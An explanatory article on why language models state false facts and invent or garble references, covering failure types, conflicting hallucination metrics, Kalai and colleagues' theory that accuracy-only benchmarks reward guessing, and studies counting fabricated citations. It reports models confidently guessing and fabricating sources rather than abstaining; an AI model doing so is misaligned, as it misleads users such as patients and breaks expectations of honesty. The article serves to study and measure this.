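# Invented citations and unreliable factual answers from language models in medicine and programming, and the case for models that cite sources

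## What can be wrong with a model's answer and its references?

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them whether two drugs are safe together or why a program keeps crashing. The answers read fluently, and many include references to published work. But some statements in the answers are false, some references are to works that do not exist, and others are to real works that do not support the answer. A reader who checks for one of these faults can easily miss the others.

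### How a model writes an answer

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it calculates a probability for every token that could come first in the answer, picks one, adds it to the text, and calculates again with the longer text in view. It repeats this until the answer ends. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, give the standard formula. For an input x and an answer y made of T tokens, it is

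p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and everything written so far, and none of them measures whether the finished sentence is true.

A model produces references by the same procedure. A database such as PubMed, the main index of medical papers, holds a record for each work, and a search either finds the record or fails. A model that answers from memory, using only what it retained from training and looking up no documents, has no record to retrieve. It produces an author's name, then a likely co-author, then the sort of title those people write, then a journal and a year. The most likely tokens may well spell out the real reference for a famous paper, but the model generates a reference to an obscure paper in the same way, and the result looks just as complete even if it is wrong.

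Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in the journal *Nature*, analyse a reference invented by an AI system. It cites a 2022 article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz on single-session interventions for mental health, in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. No such article exists, but Schleider does work on that subject. Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider, and the titles of their real papers share words with the invented one. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume. The DOI, the unique identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like that journal's real DOIs but leads nowhere.

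Memory in this sense also stops at a date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff, so the model cannot have learned of a drug warning issued that July. Retrieval-augmented generation gets around this limit. A program first searches a collection or the web, then adds the passages it finds to the model's input with the question. The model still generates its answer token by token, but every factor in the formula now depends on those passages too, and a reference can come out right because the model can copy it from them.

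A model can answer wrongly even when it has the right document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) constructs one example in which the model has no documents and one in which it does. In the first, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model, lacking the knowledge, names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. In the second, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model ignores a retrieved page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no capital, and answers "Freedstadt". A model can be good at avoiding one of these errors and bad at avoiding the other, so Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives separate scores for answers from memory, with search and from a supplied document.

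### Six kinds of failure

The following answer is made up for illustration, and every name in it is fictional. Suppose that calovane is a blood-pressure drug with an approved maximum dose of 20 mg a day. A user asks a model about it and gets this:

> The maximum dose of calovane is 40 mg a day (A). It works best in people over 75 (Hale and Marchetti, *Journal of Vascular Trials*, 2022) (B). It also lowers blood pressure in people with diabetes (Lindqvist, *Annals of Renal Practice*, 2016) (C). It prevents strokes (Hale and Osei, *Journal of Vascular Trials*, 2021) (D). Pregnant women can take it safely (St Anne's Hospital leaflet, 2015) (E). Most patients see an effect within two weeks (F).

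| Mark | Failure | What is wrong | What a reader must do to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | False claim | The maximum is 20 mg | Look up the dose somewhere else |
| B | Invented reference | Hale and the journal exist, the article does not | Search for the article, then go through the journal's archive |
| C | Garbled reference | Lindqvist's study exists, but appeared in 2018 in another journal | Compare each detail with the published record |
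| D | Unsupported citation | The trial exists, but measured only blood pressure, for twelve weeks | Open the trial and read it |
| E | Faithful report of a bad source | The leaflet does call the drug safe; later research found harm | Check the source's age and standing against newer sources |
| F | True claim with no source | Nothing, except that the reader cannot tell | Find a source |

A and F look alike on the page, and so do B, C and D. A bad reference doesn't show that the claim is false. People over 75 may still respond best to calovane, and someone else may have shown it.

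Programming answers can go wrong in the same ways. Suppose a model recommends a "retry" option that a download function does not have, and links to a documentation page that does not exist. Running the code would expose the missing option at once, but it would not reveal that a link attached to another, working line leads to a page on a different subject.

False claims in medicine can do direct harm. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) list invented medications, recommendations of drugs a patient must not take, and misread scans. They point out that patients know far too little to catch these errors.

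An invented reference is easier to catch, but checking one can take several steps. Nature's news team opened the link or DOI, searched the web if that failed, and then looked in the cited journal's archives. The team manually checked the 100 publications that a screening tool had ranked most suspicious and could not settle 13 of them. Some of the 13 cited non-English regional journals, and others had mismatches that a person could plausibly have made. A failed search is evidence that a work does not exist, and strong evidence in a well-indexed field, but not proof.

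Garbled references are harder to spot because a search can find a real work behind them. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from an automatic alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognise the cited work. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The reference gave the journal as Nature, where the preprint never appeared, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Naddaf and Quill report that one of the dental paper's authors traced the reference to a language model's suggestion, and that the journal corrected it.

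A working link can make a false reference harder to detect. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations in papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes "identifier hijacking", in which the DOI or web link is valid but belongs to a different paper from the one in the reference. A reader who clicks sees a genuine article and may check no further. To catch the error, the reader has to compare the authors, title, journal and year in the reference with those of the linked article, while allowing for innocent differences. For example, *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for programs that verify references, accepts a difference in years when a preprint came out before the final version.

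The line between a garbled reference and an invented one is partly a matter of definition, and published studies draw it in different places, which affects their counts. It makes sense to call a reference garbled if a reader can still identify one real work behind it, and invented if it combines a real author, a real journal and scraps of several titles, so that no single work matches. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on research into computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and the reference also contains verifiably fabricated details. An entry that merely omits an author does not count. *CiteAudit* always counts a reference with errors in two or more fields. People misspelled names and mistyped years long before language models existed, so a garbled reference is weak evidence that a model wrote it.

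An unsupported citation passes all of these checks. The paper exists and its bibliographic data are correct, but its text does not back the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which ranks the faults in student dissertations by severity, puts unsupported citations at level 3, above mixed-up details. Comparing the reference with a database cannot detect this fault, so a person or a program has to read the paper.

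An answer can match the paper it cites and still be false if the paper is wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes an example in which the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. A model that answers 1998 is correct but unfaithful to the text, while one that answers 2001 follows the text and gives the reader a false date with a genuine citation. In medicine, retracted studies and outdated guidelines cause the same problem.

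The last kind, an unverified claim, is hardly an error. The summary of *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (Bahamonde, 2026) states, "Unverified is not false". But a reader who does not already know the subject has to do as much work to check a true claim without a source as to check a false one.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers call many of these errors hallucinations. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* (2024) reports the criticism that this word likens a program's output to human perception. The bigger practical problem is that the word has two meanings. It can mean a claim that is false about the world, whatever text the model was given, or a claim that the supplied text does not support, even if the claim is true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses "factuality" for the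 standard in the first case and "faithfulness" for the second.

According to Liu and colleagues, "hallucination" first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence, and then summaries containing anything the document did not support. The sense "false about the world" spread later, as models became more capable. Their example is a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes's home at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation would probably mark that reply as a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering would mark it correct.

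Another pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, is often unhelpful because papers define the terms differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives a clear intrinsic case, in which a summary says that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, although the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. A summary could instead report the approval correctly but add a true detail that the article lacks. In the older usage that Liu and colleagues describe, this addition is extrinsic because the source neither confirms nor contradicts it. Agnimo and colleagues would call it intrinsic because they use that term for anything the supplied text doesn't support.

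Liu and colleagues propose that anyone measuring hallucination should first state what counts as the truth, what information the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer then contains a hallucination if at least one of its atomic claims (single checkable statements) is false by that standard. Claims that nobody can settle count as unknown. This approach seems right, and it explains their complaint that a technique which "reduces hallucinations by 40%" could be reducing almost anything.

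The rates for one model show how far apart the two senses can land. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on one leaderboard and 88% on another. The lower figure comes from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software. It gives models more than 7,700 articles to summarise, with the instruction to use nothing else, and a detection program scores each summary for consistency with the article. The rate is the share of summaries that fail, leaving out any that the model declined to write. The 88%, which the news site The Decoder reported, comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis. There the model answers questions from memory, and the rate is

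incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The 88% is the share of questions Gemini 3 Pro answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly. Because this rate leaves out correct answers, a model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the other 10 wrong has a rate of 100%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong and declines the remaining 81 has a rate of 10%, although it gives nearly as many false answers. The 13.6% measures how often Gemini 3 Pro strayed from a text, so neither figure is the chance that a given answer is false.

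The same caution applies to newer figures. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51% on this test, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. As of December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on this version, 4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of 8%, close behind the leaders, probably because it often declines to answer.

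In medicine, Kim and colleagues count an output as an error if it is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, and could alter a clinical decision. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) checks summaries of medical text against the original text. Because the standards differ, the two studies' percentages cannot be compared.

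### Three responses

Developers can try to improve the answers models give from memory, so that models state fewer falsehoods and abstain (decline to answer or admit they don't know) when they would otherwise be wrong. This involves a trade-off. Anthropic found that on factual questions without documents, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.

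Developers can also build systems that retrieve documents and cite them, so that readers can check the answers. The citations help to the extent that the sources support the answer and readers open them.

The remaining proposal is for the user to ask the model only for search terms, enter them in a search engine or a database such as PubMed, and read the sources directly. The user then gets the facts from the sources rather than the model, though a poor search term can still cause them to miss the right paper.

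## Why do models state false facts and invent references?

The most developed theory comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that learning to predict text leaves a model with some false facts even if every training document is true, and that the tests developers use then reward the model for guessing. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible statement that is false about the world. A revised version with a new experiment, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

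The running example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is Adam Kalai's birthday. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

### From writing text to judging it

Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. They then train it further to give helpful and truthful answers. The first half of the theory covers only the pretrained model.

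The goal of pretraining is to predict text. A program could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to every question or by reciting true documents word for word, but such a program would predict text in general poorly.

Kalai and colleagues get their result by turning the model into a judge of statements. Take a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Then set a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns every text a probability. Count a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The theorem is

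err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test items the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does.

The proof treats false texts that are accepted separately from true texts that are rejected. A false text above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error. Suppose that true texts below the threshold make up 10% of the training source, and so 5% of the test. If δ is small, about 10% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. True texts can make up only a small share of this output, at most |V|/|E| in total, because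 there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all the rest must be false, so the generation error is again about double the test error.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If 60% of the training text but 70% of the model's output lay above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve the model's predictions, so training pushes the model to do that. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain.

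In the version of the theorem that includes questions, a birthday question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. The |V|/|E| term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. A model that misjudged 10% of the items in a birthday test would give false answers at least 19.5% of the time, minus δ.

Judging is easy when there is a pattern to learn, so models rarely misspell words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the theory, compares this with sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training would let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

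### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no rule, so a model has no basis for stating one that was missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such missing facts are from the number of facts that appear only once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 death notices are about people who appear only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next notice is about someone new.

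The authors call the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once the singleton rate, sr. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, with N training examples, they prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If there are a billion examples and a fifth of them are singletons, this comes to 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.005 − δ, so the model errs on about 19% of such questions or more. With a million examples the third term alone is 0.12, and the bound is much weaker. They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit, so there is little room to improve the formula. Country capitals show the other extreme. They turn up in training text over and over, their singleton rate is about zero, and models seldom get them wrong.

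The theorem assumes that the training text is true and that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail, since real training text contains falsehoods that a model can copy. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

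### Why references go wrong

Much of a reference is as arbitrary as a birthday. A paper's subject gives some clue to its authors and journal, but none to its page numbers. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless don't apply the singleton theorem directly to references, because they expect few references to appear only once in the training data. Researchers want others to notice their work, so a paper usually turns up on personal web pages, in CVs, on publication servers and in other papers' reference lists. They suggest instead that models invent references because they represent the facts badly.

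The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s are an example of bad representation because they chose each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" for both sentences. It will get at least half of these sentences wrong however much text it trains on. Modern models use far more context, but they store publications as patterns spread through a network, which is less reliable than a database with a row for each title.

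This is a gap in the theory, because "the model is a poor fit" can explain almost any error after the fact. Rarity could still matter if some papers and details appear less often than others.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested this in June 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked it for six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders: depression, which has a huge literature; binge eating disorder, which has a smaller one; and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance), which has the smallest. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other dealt with digital treatments. They requested about 2,000 words and at least 20 references per review, but the reviews were only 1,096 to 1,326 words long, and one had only 17 references.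 The team then looked for all 176 references in Google Scholar, PubMed and other databases and, if necessary, in the journals' own volumes.

| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, digital treatments | Invented, both reviews | Real references without any error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% | 26 of 43 (60%) |
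| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% | 10 of 34 (29%) |

GPT-4o invented far more references for the two less-studied disorders than for depression. Asking a narrower question had no consistent effect. It made a clear difference only for binge eating. For body dysmorphic disorder, where research on digital treatments is scarcest, the narrower review had a smaller share of invented references. The abstract gives the last figure in the table as 59%, but the full results give 29%.

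The experiment was small. It had only one review for each combination of disorder and question, and references within a review are not independent, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. The request for 20 references may also have led the model to invent some, since only about a dozen trials had tested digital treatments for binge eating.

GPT-4o also made errors in the 141 references that were real. It got the DOI wrong in 38% of the references that had one, the volume in 30%, the year in 23%, the title in 16% and the list of authors in 15%. We would expect roughly this order if repetition helps a model get details right, since people mention a paper's title and authors more often than its DOI. But a DOI is also a long string, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

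These errors also clustered in the same references. If errors in the eight details the team checked had been independent, only about 10% of the real references would have been entirely correct, but 55% were. Some of the difference arises because a reference with the wrong journal tends to have the wrong volume and DOI too. The rest suggests that GPT-4o had retained nearly all the details of some papers and only a few details of others.

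### Can a model tell which references it has invented?

If a model has learned only fragments of a paper, its answers to other questions about that paper might reveal this. Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai (2023) looked for such signs in models of that time in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They define "hallucination" as text with little or no basis in the training data, and use the web as a substitute for that data. They asked each model for five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if a search for the exact words found nothing.

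They then questioned each model about its own titles without letting it look anything up. For the direct question, they asked ten times whether the paper existed and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect question, they asked who wrote the paper in three separate sessions and scored how closely the lists of authors agreed. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for descriptions, since it is easier to agree on a false "yes" than on false details. In one example, a model attributed the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to four people in one session and to three entirely different people in another.

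Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4. In a random pair of one real and one invented title, the real one scored higher about 89% of the time with the best direct question and 88% with the indirect one, compared with 50% by chance. The methods were not effective for GPT-3 and the smaller Llama 2 models.

GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three sessions, it named Hillier and Lieberman as the authors because the title was so close to that of their real book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. Some real papers also looked invented because the model couldn't name their authors.

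Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that searching for references is a better way to catch invented ones than this method. All of these models are also now obsolete. The result still matters for the theory because GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles even though training had often given it enough information to flag them as doubtful.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. However unsure the model is, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

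Nine of the ten influential benchmarks checked in the paper gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains factual errors. SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software, scores a wrong repair the same as a statement that the model is unsure.

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect to score

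c − (1 − c) × L

This is positive when c is greater than L/(1 + L). So if answers should be given only above some confidence threshold t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the preprint misprints this as 2), and 9 at 0.9. The table gives the expected score of an answer at three levels of confidence; abstaining always scores 0.

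| Threshold t | Penalty L | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Such penalties are not new, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question should state the penalty, a format they call an open rubric, and that the main benchmarks should adopt it. Otherwise a model has no information about whether a wild guess is harmless, as on some exams, or dangerous, as in advice about a dose. They also argue that one model could be best under every stated penalty by adjusting its caution to each, which is impossible when the penalty is hidden because no single level of caution is best for all penalties.

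The *Nature* version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no scoring rule in the question, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on most of the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, even though it gave nearly four times as many false answers. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

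In February 2026 the authors also tried a simple precaution on four stronger models. Each model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
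| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On an ordinary accuracy test the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who cares about leaderboards has a reason to leave it out. Under open rubrics it always helps, but the middle column is a little generous because, when there was no penalty, the procedure was changed so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. A hidden penalty of 1 would also have favoured the check for all four models, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using penalties than for announcing them.

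It also revealed considerable overconfidence. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

### Objections

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, although some researchers hold that they are and the lower bounds seem to support that view. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. Their theorem implies only that a model without errors must have a large δ, which means that its output departs from the distribution of its training text. Later training can cause this departure, for example by making the model abstain more often.

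Web search reduces hallucinations, since a model that can look up a birthday needn't have memorised it, but it doesn't make the theory obsolete. Some searches find nothing, and grading on accuracy alone then rewards a guess as much as before. Search may also not help with other kinds of error. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processed the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters. A related model that spelled the word out step by step got it right.

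Grading answers as right, wrong or abstaining is crude. A wrong page number and a tenfold overdose carry the same penalty, and a long answer with one small slip is marked wrong, as is one that is false throughout. The paper acknowledges this, calling its own scheme "a false trichotomy" that at least improves on a false dichotomy. It also acknowledges that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour under an open rubric might not carry over to ordinary conversation.

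The claim that benchmarks keep hallucinations going has the weakest evidence of any part of the theory. The *Nature* experiment shows which methods a scoring rule favours. It doesn't show that developers leave out useful methods because of their scores, and nobody in these papers trained otherwise identical models under different rules. GPT-5-mini was much more cautious than o4-mini even though accuracy still dominated the leaderboards, so developers evidently respond to other pressures too. Kalai and colleagues grant that hallucination rates have fallen substantially, and their more modest claim that better incentives would make further progress easier is plausible.

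### Knowledge and restraint

If guessing depends on incentives as well as knowledge, a model could guess often or rarely however much it knows. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, measures knowledge and guessing separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Its questions cover subjects including health and software engineering, and its instructions tell models to answer only if confident. These instructions are close to an open rubric but don't include a number.

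A grading program sorts the answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Two of the measures cover all the questions:

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a), and the net score is the penalty rule with L = 1. A model that always abstained would have a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the first results, from November 2025. In those results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%.

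The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It doesn't give a fully correct answer to 21% of them, and in those cases it gives a wrong answer about 57% of the time (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding).

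Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so at most 4 or 5 in 100 of its answers can be wrong, whatever its accuracy. But it answers fewer questions correctly, with an accuracy no higher than about 66%, because it is not among the top three models by net score and the third-best score is 64.

Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If Carbon's accuracy is as high as 66%, then about 1.4 of its answers in 100 are wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Fable scores slightly higher, at 67 to 64.6. With a penalty of 3, Carbon scores higher, at 62 to 43. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than if it had answered nothing. Fable might well abstain more if the instructions stated such a penalty. The questions are also deliberately hard, so neither model errs this often in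 everyday use.

A model also doesn't need to be large to decline questions it would probably get wrong, as the low hallucination rate of the small LFM3-1.7B illustrates. One possible reason, according to OpenAI, is that a small model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Headline scores seem to have begun changing in the way Kalai and colleagues want. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the firm's main index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination (scored as 100% minus the hallucination rate). A model that refused every question would get the full 5 points for avoiding hallucination. Still, a developer can now gain on this leaderboard by teaching a model to abstain when it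 would otherwise be wrong.

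## How often do models invent or garble references?

Researchers measure how often models invent or garble references by asking for references and looking them up. Walters and Wilder (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. References to real works were often wrong too. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 diagnose 201 medical cases and support its diagnoses with references. They checked one reference per case and found that 70 were correct, 91 were incorrect and 40 were to works that did not exist.

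Those models are obsolete. In tests of newer ones, the share of invented references ranges from zero to 98%, depending on the model, the request and how the study defines "invented".

### ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines

In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned each of 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into a question that asked for references. The guidelines covered hip fractures, rotator cuff injuries, hip dysplasia in children and cancer in the thigh bone. In February and March 2026, five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5 and compared the references with PubMed. The 350 queries produced 2,736 references.

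ChatGPT-5 invented 195 of the references (7.13%) and got all seven details right in 1,350 (49.34%). Only 28 queries (8%) returned a list with no errors.

| Detail | References with an error |
| --- | --- |
| PubMed number | 37.3% |
| Title | 30.7% |
| Pages | 27.5% |
| Volume | 25.6% |
| Journal | 18.9% |
| Authors | 16.2% |
| Year | 7.2% |

Some titles combined the titles of two similar papers, and some PubMed numbers were off by one digit. The students counted any discrepancy as an error.

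Web search was on, but nobody controlled or recorded whether ChatGPT used it for a given question. The 7% is therefore a rate for the chatbot as people use it, not for a model answering from memory. It may be a little too high, because the definition of an invented reference included real studies that PubMed doesn't index.

The errors were concentrated in some lists. If they had fallen at random, a list of eight references (the median length) would have been flawless about 0.4% of the time, since 0.4934⁸ ≈ 0.004. In fact, 8% of all lists were flawless. Shorter lists explain some of the difference. ChatGPT may also have searched the web for only some questions, but we can't tell from the study.

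### Answering from memory

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of models without web search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. A program then searched four indexes for every title the models gave, and the researchers reviewed possible matches by hand.

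The models invented a reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate, 98.4%.

Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, at 10.2% overall, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it invented the reference in 21.3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%, so its answers were less likely to contain an invented reference.

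Models that named real papers equally often could differ widely in how accurately they cited them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6%, the best result of any model, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 19.9%. The difference came mainly from errors in the author lists. Across all models, references to real papers with working identifiers had the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96%, but the right list of authors only 52%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the others.

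The task may have been harder than an ordinary request. Of the 69 missing references, 50 were invented ones that the team had previously found in print, so some passages may have no suitable paper to cite. The models hardly ever repeated these invented references and made up new ones instead.

The spread is similar in computer science. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields and extracted 331,809 references from the answers. About half matched no known work. The invented share ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team manually checked 400 of the references counted as invented and confirmed that 392 were.

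Switching on web search for half of these requests had no consistent effect. This is weak evidence against search, because the team reached the models through an intermediary service and warns that its settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

### With web search

Search should help most with garbled references, because the correct details are usually online. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names of 931 real papers (only the first author if there were three or more) and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a standard format for storing references. The models searched the web for 97.4% of the entries.

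They got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Most of the errors were omissions. Of all the details, 10.1% were missing, 1.8% were made up and 1.0% belonged to another paper. The scoring overstates accuracy on authors because it checked only the first author's surname, which was already in the request. When all surnames are required, accuracy on authors falls from 91% to 80%.

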